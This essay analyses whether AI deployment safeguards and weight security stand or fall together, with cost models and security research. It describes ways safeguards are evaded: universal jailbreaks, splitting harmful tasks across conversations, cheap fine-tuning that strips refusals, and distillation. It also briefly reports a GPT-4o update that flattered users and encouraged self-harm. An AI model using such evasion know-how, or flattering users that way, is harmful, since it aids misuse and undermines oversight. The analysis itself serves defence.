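# Do AI misuse safeguards and model weight security stand or fall together?

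## What are the two barriers, and what does the weakest-link argument say?

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly sell access over the internet and keep the models on their own servers. They rely on two barriers to prevent misuse. Deployment safeguards stop customers from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for a biological weapon, and weight security stops anyone from copying the model and running it elsewhere. The weakest-link argument says that each barrier is useless without the other, because attackers will take the easier way in. A thief with a copy of the model can ignore the safeguards, and a customer who can trick the model into helping has no reason to steal it.

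### Weights and hosted models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Producing them is slow and expensive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model is cheap. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled attacker might infer it from the weights.

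Few stolen secrets are as ready to use as model weights. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build the security team at the AI developer Anthropic, drew the contrast in a 2024 interview with Filan, *30 - AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. He said that China stole the plans of the F-35 fighter and learned a good deal from them, but could not print out an aircraft.

Users of a hosted model reach it only through the developer's service and never hold the weights. The service may be a chat application or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes release options ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use, through hosted models, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

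Hosting a model lets its developer keep control of it after release. Shevlane (2022) explained in *Structured Access* that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without knowing how it works. Hosting lets people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can set rules on queries, watch for abuse, shut out users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that later turns out to be harmful. The developer can do none of this once a copy is on someone else's computer.

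### How a dangerous request meets the safeguards

A user who wants a hosted model's help with a biological weapon needs an account, and the developer may vet applicants before granting one.

The request then goes to a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones in real time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A light first check screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second check that is more accurate but takes more computation. Because the first check only escalates and never refuses, it can tolerate many false alarms; in one version it escalated about a tenth of traffic. In the latest version the first check is a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations and so adds almost no computation.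 The guard keeps scoring the answer while the model produces it, and scores it together with the question because a reply in riddles or code words may look harmless on its own. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic.

The developer also trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests, using demonstrations and ratings from human annotators. Developers make these refusals more robust with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards of this kind, which are in the weights, from external ones such as filters and monitors. Someone who steals the weights escapes the external safeguards, which stay on the developer's servers, but still has to remove the trained-in refusals, usually with some further training.

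If a request gets past both, the developer may still identify the sender later. In May 2025 Anthropic described a wider layer of monitoring behind the real-time guard, including offline classifiers and a bug bounty for people who find ways through. A developer that spots a malicious user can close the account and retrain the guard on jailbreaks like the one it found. But monitoring can miss some misuse. One known trick is to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations.

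A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field. Developers fear this kind most because someone building a weapon needs a long series of answers and would otherwise have to keep finding new jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 protections target universal jailbreaks, not narrower ones or single facts that anyone can look up. "Cheap jailbreaks" in the weakest-link argument should therefore mean universal ones, since a jailbreak that extracts a single answer doesn't defeat the safeguards.

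### Weight security and RAND's five levels

Weight security covers every measure that keeps outsiders and insiders from copying a model's weights. RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, including exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords, compromising suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND warned that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. This barrier therefore has weakest links of its own.

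In 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 separate security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The company had also begun to limit the rate at which data can leave its secure servers. This limit helps because the weights are so large. A thief has to move a great deal of data, and the unusual traffic can reveal the theft.

RAND grades weight security by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each.

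| Security level | Attack it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
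| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the very best institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that it can. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop all attackers, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND excluded misuse through legitimate APIs from its scope, so a high security level is little evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak.

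As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to Bengio and colleagues. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a couple of weeks, Ladish recalled, someone had put them online for anyone to download.

### The argument step by step

Half (a), in which theft defeats the safeguards:

1. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
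2. So if attackers can steal the weights, they can get the dangerous help however good the safeguards are.

Half (b), in which jailbreaks defeat the security:

3. Whoever has a working jailbreak can get the dangerous help from the hosted model without holding the weights.
4. So if jailbreaks are cheap, attackers can get the dangerous help however well the developer guards the weights.

Conclusion:

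5. Safeguards are worth having only if theft is hard, and weight security is worth having only if jailbreaks are hard.

Writers on AI security have asserted half (a) for years. Shevlane put it in general terms in 2022, writing that a developer who wants to protect its controls on use must also keep people from modifying or reproducing the system, which includes defending strongly against theft from its servers. In 2024 RAND wrote that someone with the weights could readily abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring". Ladish told Filan the same year that anyone with the weights can easily remove the safeguards. He had seen colleagues undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for a couple of hundred dollars. Developers accept the point too. Anthropic explained in 2025 that it has security controls because compromised weights could let people use its models "without deployment protections".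 *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could distribute the model at scale after removing its safeguards. The technical paper *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) notes that guard models remain useful at deployment but cannot stop people who already hold the weights from altering them.

Until the middle of 2025, this mattered little because developers could say that their models had no dangerous abilities to misuse. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published that August on a site that tracks developers' safety practices, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their strongest models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. Their case for safety then had to depend on preventing extremists from both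 misusing the API and obtaining the weights.

Half (b) is harder to attribute to anyone. Its clearest statement is in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which rejects it. The paper reports a "common objection" to spending on weight security, without naming anyone who holds it: bad actors do not need the weights, because they have much easier ways to abuse a model and will use those. Metta and colleagues reply that researchers had used two open-weight models to generate jailbreaks that also worked on hosted models, including GPT-4 and Claude. That is a good reason to worry about publishing weights, but it does not answer the objection, because an attacker who already has a jailbreak for a hosted model still has no need to steal that model. Half (b) is best read as the reasoning of half (a) with the barriers exchanged.

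### The hidden premises

The steps above follow, and add up to useful advice, only with some assumptions that people who use the argument seldom spell out:

6. The same attackers can try both routes.
7. Both routes give the attacker the same thing.
8. There is no third route to the same help.

Premise 6 allows steps 2 and 4 to treat "attackers" as a single group, but it is far from obvious. RAND's scale runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and a developer at SL3 has probably shut out everyone below a serious state-backed operation. Anyone with an account and some patience can try a jailbreak. If only states can steal the weights, the safeguards may still be what stops everyone else from misusing the model. The premise could still hold, as AI Lab Watch points out, because a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly, and they would then reach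 people who could never have stolen them.

Premise 7 treats a stolen copy of the model as equivalent to a series of jailbroken answers. A thief gets a model that nobody can monitor or recall, but has to find the hardware to run it. A jailbreaker uses the developer's hardware but may lose the jailbreak or the account at any moment, and Anthropic expects to fix jailbreaks quickly once it knows of them. In an online discussion, Parker asked whether getting the weights and retraining the model is significantly more useful to an attacker than disguising one's intentions with a pretext. If it is, weight security still offers some protection even when pretexts work. The comparison also depends on the attacker's motive. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing infrastructure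 to compete with OpenAI on price. Such a thief must want the weights for another purpose, which a jailbreak may or may not serve.

The two halves of the argument would hold without premise 8, but the practical advice would not. People conclude from the argument that a developer should strengthen both barriers together. This helps only if attackers cannot bypass both, and they may be able to do so by using other models. AI Lab Watch notes that a developer's safeguards need only keep its model from adding to what attackers can already get from open-weight, weakly guarded and stolen models.

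An attacker can also use distillation, which means training a similar model on the original's outputs without ever accessing its weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks this is hard to prevent without making the product less useful. RAND counts distillation among its 38 ways to steal weights, so whether it is a third route or a form of theft partly depends on how one classifies it. A related attack uses the API to recover parts of the model itself. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, cites researchers who spent less than $20 to recover one layer of some OpenAI production models, which is far short of a working copy. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

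Distillation also links the two barriers in a way the numbered steps omit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's refusals would hinder attackers trying to distil its dangerous capabilities in particular, because they could not collect the outputs to train on. A low-effort universal jailbreak would remove that obstacle, letting attackers build a copy as well as get answers.

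## When is a defence with two ways in only as strong as the weaker one?

Real barriers fail only some of the time, or only against some people, so the stronger of the two usually keeps some value, and simple arithmetic shows how much. The weakest-link argument assumes instead that a barrier either keeps attackers out or is worthless.

### The chance of a breach

Let j be the chance that attackers find a universal jailbreak for a hosted model within some period, say a year, and let t be the chance that they steal its weights in the same period. Assume for now that the two events are independent, so that neither makes the other more likely. The developer avoids a breach only if both barriers hold. The safeguards hold with probability 1 − j and the weight security with probability 1 − t, so:

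chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − j)(1 − t)

If j is 10% and t is 20%, both barriers hold 72% of the time, so the chance of a breach is 28%. On these assumptions, the defence as a whole is weaker than its weaker barrier, which fails 20% of the time.

Suppose the developer now improves its weight security and cuts t from 20% to 10%. The chance of a breach falls by nine points, from 28% to 19%. If j were 90%, the same improvement would lower the chance of a breach by only one point, from 92% to 91%. In general, each point off t takes 1 − j points off the chance of a breach. Weight security makes a difference whenever the safeguards hold, so it is useless only when j is 1. Likewise, each point off j takes 1 − t points off the chance of a breach, so safeguards are useless only when theft is certain.

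In reliability engineering, Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which a system's reliability changes as one part's reliability changes. Rausand derives it in the lecture slides *Component Importance* for a system that fails when either of two parts fails. Each part's measure equals the reliability of the other part, so the same improvement helps the system more when made to the less reliable part. This proves the advice to fix the weakest link, but only for improvements of equal size and without considering what each one costs.

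One reason to expect j to be large is that many people can try a jailbreak. If each of 1,000 people independently has only a 0.1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

An extra route in weakens a defence, but an extra layer that the attacker must also get through strengthens it. If a jailbreak beats the classifier guard 30% of the time and the model's trained refusals 50% of the time, and the two are independent, it beats both only 15% of the time. With layers, unlike routes, a one-point cut in the failure rate helps more when it is made to the stronger one. Cutting the guard's rate helps in the 50% of cases where the refusals fail, but cutting the refusals' rate helps only in the 30% where the guard fails.

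### An attacker who takes the cheaper route

The formula treats jailbreaks and thefts as accidents, but attackers choose what to try. An attacker with time for only one attempt will pick the route with the better odds, so the chance of a breach is the larger of j and t. An attacker who can keep trying until something works will care more about the time and money each route takes.

Let J be the cost of finding and using a universal jailbreak, and T the cost of stealing the weights and running the copy. If both routes give the attacker the same help, the attacker takes the cheaper one, or gives up if it is over budget. This is the strict form of the weakest-link argument. When J is $14,000 and T is $10 million, raising T to $50 million doesn't change what any attacker does. Layers differ from alternative routes here too, because an attacker who must defeat both the guard and the refusals pays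 for both.

Researchers have begun to quantify J. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines it as the expected dollars an attacker spends before finding a jailbreak that works on at least a set share of requests in a dangerous field. A single price is a simplification. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead uses a curve relating the time an attacker spends evading the safeguards to the number of requests that then succeed. It combines this curve with a distribution of how long novices, defined as people with little experience and less than $30,000, would keep trying. In this model, better safeguards make some novices give up and leave others with only part of the help they wanted.

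### What economists mean by a weakest link

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods that a community supplies jointly. He pointed out that the amount available to everyone is sometimes the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and sometimes the largest, which he called the best-shot case. People tend to undersupply all such goods, but the problem is milder with a weakest link, and worse with a best shot, than in the case economists had usually assumed, where individual contributions add up.

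In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the idea to computer systems that depend on the efforts of many programmers and administrators. He gives the example of a city wall, which protects only as well as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than the least willing builder, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system. When people's costs differ, adding more people makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

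Unlike these builders, an AI developer pays for both barriers itself and has no neighbour to leave the work to. It most resembles the planner in Varian's model, who chooses everyone's effort for the common good. The planner sets all the efforts equal, since anything above the minimum is wasted, and can raise the minimum only by raising every effort. Reliability therefore takes more total effort than it would if one person's effort were enough. A developer with two ways in to defend faces the same problem, because past a certain point it has to buy both more safeguards and more security to get any extra protection.

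Most of Varian's analysis has no attacker, but a short section near the end adds one. The defender and the attacker each put in effort, and the outcome depends on the difference between the two. If the defender's ratio of costs to potential losses is lower than the attacker's ratio of costs to potential gains, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A developer in the first position only has to make misuse not worth the attacker's effort, which is easier than making it impossible.

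The "iterated weakest link" model (Böhme and Moore, 2010) is the closest match to the developer's problem. In it, one defender faces many threats, and one attacker exploits the cheapest if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender can only estimate it. Böhme and Moore use the example of British payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases where no card was present. The banks had expected fraud in shops to fall, but had not foreseen how fast criminals would switch.

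It can be rational to wait for attacks before adding some defences. In a numerical example with 25 threats, Böhme and Moore compared a defender who must choose all its defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing which attacks succeed. With moderate uncertainty, the first installs 12 defences and the second starts with nine. The second suffers attacks in about 6% of rounds, compared with about 2% for the first, but earns a return of 53% on its security spending, compared with 31%. With more uncertainty, the first defender installs nothing because it can't tell where spending would help.

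That conclusion suits jailbreaks better than theft. Each successful attack in the example costs the defender $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from its losses. A developer can learn from a jailbreak in much the same way, by fixing it and closing accounts, if the harm in the meantime is small. It can't learn from the theft of its weights with so little damage, because nobody can recall the copy. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and they note that harm to others may call for more protection than the defender would choose. With biological weapons, nearly all of the harm falls on others.

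### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 amateurs have $1,000 each to spend on getting dangerous help from a hosted model, 20 criminal groups have $1 million each, and 3 states have $100 million each. Each attacker takes the cheaper of the two routes if they can afford it.

| Cost of a jailbreak (J) | Cost of theft (T) | Who gets the help | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
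| $300 | $10 million | Everyone | 1,023 |
| $14,000 | $10 million | Criminal groups and states | 23 |
| $2 million | $10 million | States | 3 |
| $2 million | $500,000 | Criminal groups and states | 23 |

In the first three rows, T stays at $10 million and all the improvement comes from better safeguards. Raising J from $300 to $14,000 shuts out the amateurs, and raising it to $2 million shuts out the criminal groups as well. Nobody steals the weights, because a jailbreak is always cheaper. Weight security still matters, because when T falls to $500,000 in the last row, the 20 criminal groups get back in by theft, which undoes the second improvement to the safeguards. The same fall in T would have made no difference when J was $300, because everyone could already afford a jailbreak. As in the formula for chances, weight security matters more when the safeguards are better.

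A stolen copy may also spread beyond the thief. Suppose that without a leak only the three states can get the help, that at least one of them steals the weights, and that there is a 5% chance the copy leaks to everyone. A leak would give the help to the other 1,020 attackers, so the chance of one adds 5% of 1,020, or 51, to the expected number of attackers with help, raising it from 3 to 54. The likelihood of such leaks is disputed, but even a small chance of one adds more to the expected number than the thieves do when the other attackers far outnumber them.

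In the strict model, this leak would not happen with J at $2 million and T at $10 million, because the states would choose the jailbreak. It can happen only if a state wants the weights for another reason, such as running the model without being watched, or if a jailbreak costs more than theft. Suppose the developer improves its safeguards until J is $12 million and leaves T at $10 million. The same three states still get in, but now by theft. Because stolen weights can leak, the better safeguards raise the expected number of attackers with access from 3 to 54.

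The chance of a leak also rises with the number of thieves. If each theft separately carries the 5% chance and three states steal the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%, which adds about 145 to the expected number. With T at $500,000 and J at $2 million, all 23 groups and states would steal it, and the chance of at least one leak would be 69%, so the amateurs would probably get the model too.

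These totals give every attacker equal weight, however much harm each could do. A developer that expected a state to do a thousand times as much harm as an amateur would have to give each state a thousand times the weight, and shutting out the amateurs would then seem much less valuable.

### Where the next dollar should go

When each barrier is measured by its chance of failing, the rule for where to spend the next dollar follows from the breach formula. The developer estimates how many points the dollar would take off j, the chance that the safeguards fail, and multiplies that by 1 − t. It then estimates how many points the dollar would take off t, the chance that weight security fails, and multiplies that by 1 − j. The dollar should go where the product is larger. If j is 50% and t is 10%, a point off j lowers the chance of a breach by 0.9 points, and a point off t lowers it by 0.5. The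 developer should then spend on safeguards unless a dollar would take more than 1.8 times as many points off t as off j. So it can still be right to improve the stronger barrier if doing so is cheap enough.

When attacks and defences have costs, the classic answer comes from *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004). A defender with a fixed budget wants to make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. The attacker knows about every improvement and tries one way in after another, starting with the most attractive, the one with the lowest cost relative to its chance of success. If a dollar of defence adds the same amount to the attacker's cost everywhere, the defender should spend on the most attractive way in until it is only as attractive as the next one, then keep the two equally attractive. For a developer whose model costs $14,000 to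 jailbreak and whose weights cost $10 million to steal, that means spending on safeguards for a long time before spending more on weight security.

Azaiez and Bier point out several limits to their model. If one target is much cheaper to defend than another, it may not be best to defend the most attractive target first. But if the attacker can afford to attack only one target, defending any other than the most attractive may still be a mistake. Some computer attacks cost the attacker almost nothing, and for these it makes more sense to treat defence as lowering the attack's chance of success. Following their rule can also waste money by raising the cost of an attack far beyond what any attacker could pay.

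In the invented example, raising J from $14,000 to $900,000 deters nobody, because no attacker has a budget between those figures. The criminal groups drop out only when J passes $1 million. After that, more spending achieves nothing until both J and T are above $100 million. That may be out of reach, as Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A developer that knew every attacker's budget would raise its defences just past the next budget it could afford to exceed, then stop. Real developers don't know the budgets, and Azaiez and Bier consider their approach most reasonable in that situation.

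The possibility of leaks calls for one change to the rule. The developer should still spend on whichever route is cheaper for the attackers it can still hope to shut out, but it should keep T comfortably above J, raising T before improvements to the safeguards push J past it. If J and T are equal, attackers have no reason to prefer one route, and the developer would much rather they chose the jailbreak, which it can fix.

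### Linked failures and free jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and thefts may not be independent. Suppose the chance of a jailbreak in a given year is 30% and the chance of a theft is 20%. If they are independent, the chance of a breach is 44%. If thefts happen only in years when someone also finds a jailbreak, it is 30%, the same as if nobody could steal the weights. Reducing the chance of theft then doesn't help, and the defence is exactly as strong as its weaker side. If the two never happen in the same year, the chance of a breach is 50%, and each percentage point cut from the chance of theft lowers it by a full point. The value of spending more on weight security therefore depends on how often theft would succeed when jailbreaks fail. The more often the two failures coincide, the more of the money should go to the weaker barrier.

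Layered defences are weaker when their failures are linked. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. When an attacker needs only one of several ways in, links between them help the defender. *AI Security Leaderboard* treats a model with ten independent vulnerabilities as easier to break than one with ten versions of the same vulnerability, since an attacker who fails with one version will probably fail with the rest.

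Shared weaknesses are still bad for a developer. An administrator's account that could both switch off the classifier guard and copy the weights would be an additional way in. Suppose j and t are each 10% and such an account adds a separate 2% chance that both barriers fail. The chance of a breach rises only from 19% to about 21%, because the account is a third route beside two larger ones. If an attacker instead had to get past two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the same 2% would roughly triple the chance of getting past both, from 1% to 3%. A developer should therefore look for shared weaknesses first among the layers of its safeguards, where it relies on one layer to catch what another misses.

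The model so far makes every attacker pay J for a jailbreak, but someone who finds one can post it for others to use free. With J at $14,000, one post by a criminal group raises the number of attackers who get the help from 23 to 1,023. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot case on the attackers' side. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which the attackers' best effort is matched against the defenders' worst. In every equilibrium, exactly one attacker makes any effort. In some equilibria, that attacker values the prize less than others do, though at least a quarter as much as the one who values it most.

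Their model has a group of defenders, whereas the AI case has one developer, but their findings about attackers fit jailbreaks well. J should be measured for the person who finds jailbreaks most easily and is willing to post them, who may have no wish to misuse the model. Making the search harder for a typical amateur achieves little if amateurs can copy a posted jailbreak.

The developer's best reply is to find and fix posted jailbreaks within days. That soon shuts the 1,000 amateurs out again, and spending on faster detection does more good than spending on making the first jailbreak harder to find. With quick fixes, preventing theft of the weights still matters a great deal, because a leak would let the amateurs in for good. If posted jailbreaks keep working, a leak would let in nobody new, since everyone who wants the help already has it.

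## What is left of the safeguards once the weights are stolen?

Once someone steals a hosted model's weights, the safeguards that run on the developer's servers are plainly lost. Whether the safeguards trained into the model are also lost depends on how much work they take to undo. The first half of the weakest-link argument is that theft defeats both kinds.

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because there is no confirmed theft to study. Anyone who downloads one can run and alter it in private, much as a thief could with stolen weights.

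### Safeguards that stay behind

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its classifier guard, even if they stole the guard too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) considers it worthwhile for developers to publish filters with open-weight models, but likewise notes that users can trivially disable them.

Monitoring stops because the thief's questions never reach the developer's servers. Vetting and bans stop mattering because the thief needs no account.

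Fixes don't reach the stolen copy either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot take back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fix to an open-weight model helps only if its users choose to install it. A thief has no reason to install one, so a jailbreak that works on the day of the theft will keep working on the copy indefinitely.

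| Safeguard | Where it operates | After theft |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and account bans | The developer's service | Gone |
| Classifier guard | A separate model on the developer's servers | Gone |
| Monitoring | The developer's records of use | Gone |
| Fixes after a jailbreak | Updates to the hosted model and its guard | Never reach the copy |
| Refusal training | The weights | Present, but cheap to remove |
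| Training meant to resist tampering | The weights | Present, and somewhat harder to remove |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Absent from the weights | Still absent until someone puts it back |

In the earlier example of layered safeguards, a jailbreak got past both the guard and the model's refusals 15% of the time. On a stolen copy, it only has to get past the refusals, so it succeeds 50% of the time. If it fails, the thief can try as many other jailbreaks as time allows, with no account to lose.

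British and American government agencies have tested American closed-weight models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which is roughly the state a stolen copy would be in. The public versions have these safeguards switched on. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the tasks were to exploit flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their choosing in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

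### Removing refusals

Refusal training survives the theft, but a thief can undo it cheaply by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing this to the largest version of Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, and the altered one refused five. Fine-tuning did not lower the model's scores on two tests of general ability, which rose by about a point.

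Fine-tuning may not be necessary. A simple jailbreak alone lowered the original models' refusal rates to between 35% and 55% on another set of harmful requests. In the government tests, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempted exploits and other offensive operations despite its safeguards.

The price of removing a model's safeguards hardly matters now. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and a thief who can't devise a method could copy theirs. Fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its refusals.

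Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets a test for the safeguards on models that need ASL-3 protection. Testers must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this may be "difficult or impossible" to show if the weights are released, because fine-tuning will probably remove the safeguards easily. The same applies if untrusted users get unmoderated access to fine-tuning, so users can remove a model's refusals without stealing its weights.

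Under the policy, Anthropic is just as cautious when it measures how dangerous a model is. It assumes that theft and jailbreaks are possible and tests versions of the model without refusal training, so in effect it doesn't count refusals as protection against a thief. But the footnote applies to safeguards that hide an ability the model still has. A model with no dangerous knowledge could pass the test even after its weights were public, because there would be little for an attacker to extract.

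### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. Some methods are forms of unlearning, extra training meant to make a model forget a topic. Researchers usually measure a defence by how many fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights) it survives.

Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best resisted for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues also doubt that step counts are a useful measure of resistance to real attackers, since even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

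*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* offers an explanation for the failures. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would make the desired answers more likely. Unlearning lowers the chance of a forbidden answer today but leaves the gradient alone. For one small step of size η, the gain in forbidden ability is at most about

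η × L × ‖g‖

Here g is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability, and L limits how fast that ability can change as the weights move. A model can do very badly on forbidden questions and still have a large g, in which case a little training may restore much of the ability.

An experiment on a small model supports this. The model had never learned certain facts about a set of authors, and researchers applied four unlearning methods to keep it ignorant of those facts. They then trained it on the facts. This training raised the model's score on a measure of how readily it reproduces facts from 0.032 to 0.257 when one method had been applied, and from 0.112 to 0.326 when another had.

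Their remedy is to find the internal units that such training would change most and push them into a range where they barely respond to it. This method resisted retraining better than existing ones across several families of models. Earlier defences also looked strong until outsiders attacked them, so I treat this result as an upper bound on the method's resistance. Fine-tuning is also only one kind of tampering, and Casper and colleagues list several others that nobody has yet properly tested against tamper-resistant models.

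### Knowledge the model never had

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were put back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

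The researchers tested the effect of the filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, since those can be answered without knowing the subject. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

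O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier defences had managed. They also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of a topic. It soon failed even when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

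It is less clear how much this would hinder a thief. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands. They expect good training material to be the bottleneck. The material and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That is a much bigger obstacle than a $200 training run, but nobody has measured how good the material would have to be.

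An attacker can also get round filtering by giving the model a passage that contains the answer, which the filtered models could use well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. O'Brien and colleagues think a model used this way would give limited help, because someone who can find the right passage can read it. I find this only partly reassuring. Experts search their own fields better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that models that know a subject have the same advantage over models that don't. If so, a filtered model would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one, though no one had tested this directly on large models.

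O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could train it without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, open only to trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would not get that knowledge. The developer would also have to guard the database, but trusted biologists could still use the knowledge in it.

Filtering has a mixed record elsewhere. It seems to work for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics. It does little to stop a model from being toxic or complying with harmful requests, perhaps because these need no precise knowledge. A filter that OpenAI researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and lightly trained by commercial standards, and it is uncertain whether larger models, which learn more from less data, would need stricter filters. Larger models might also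 infer some of the filtered information from harmless material. Training on false information is no substitute for filtering, since the models often did better on the dangerous questions when O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately wrong biology to the data.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removing security content from training at full commercial scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, saying it would publish the weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the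 ordinary coding work.

The company then compared versions trained with and without the cuts. In its in-house test, a model must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks within three attempts. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
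| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
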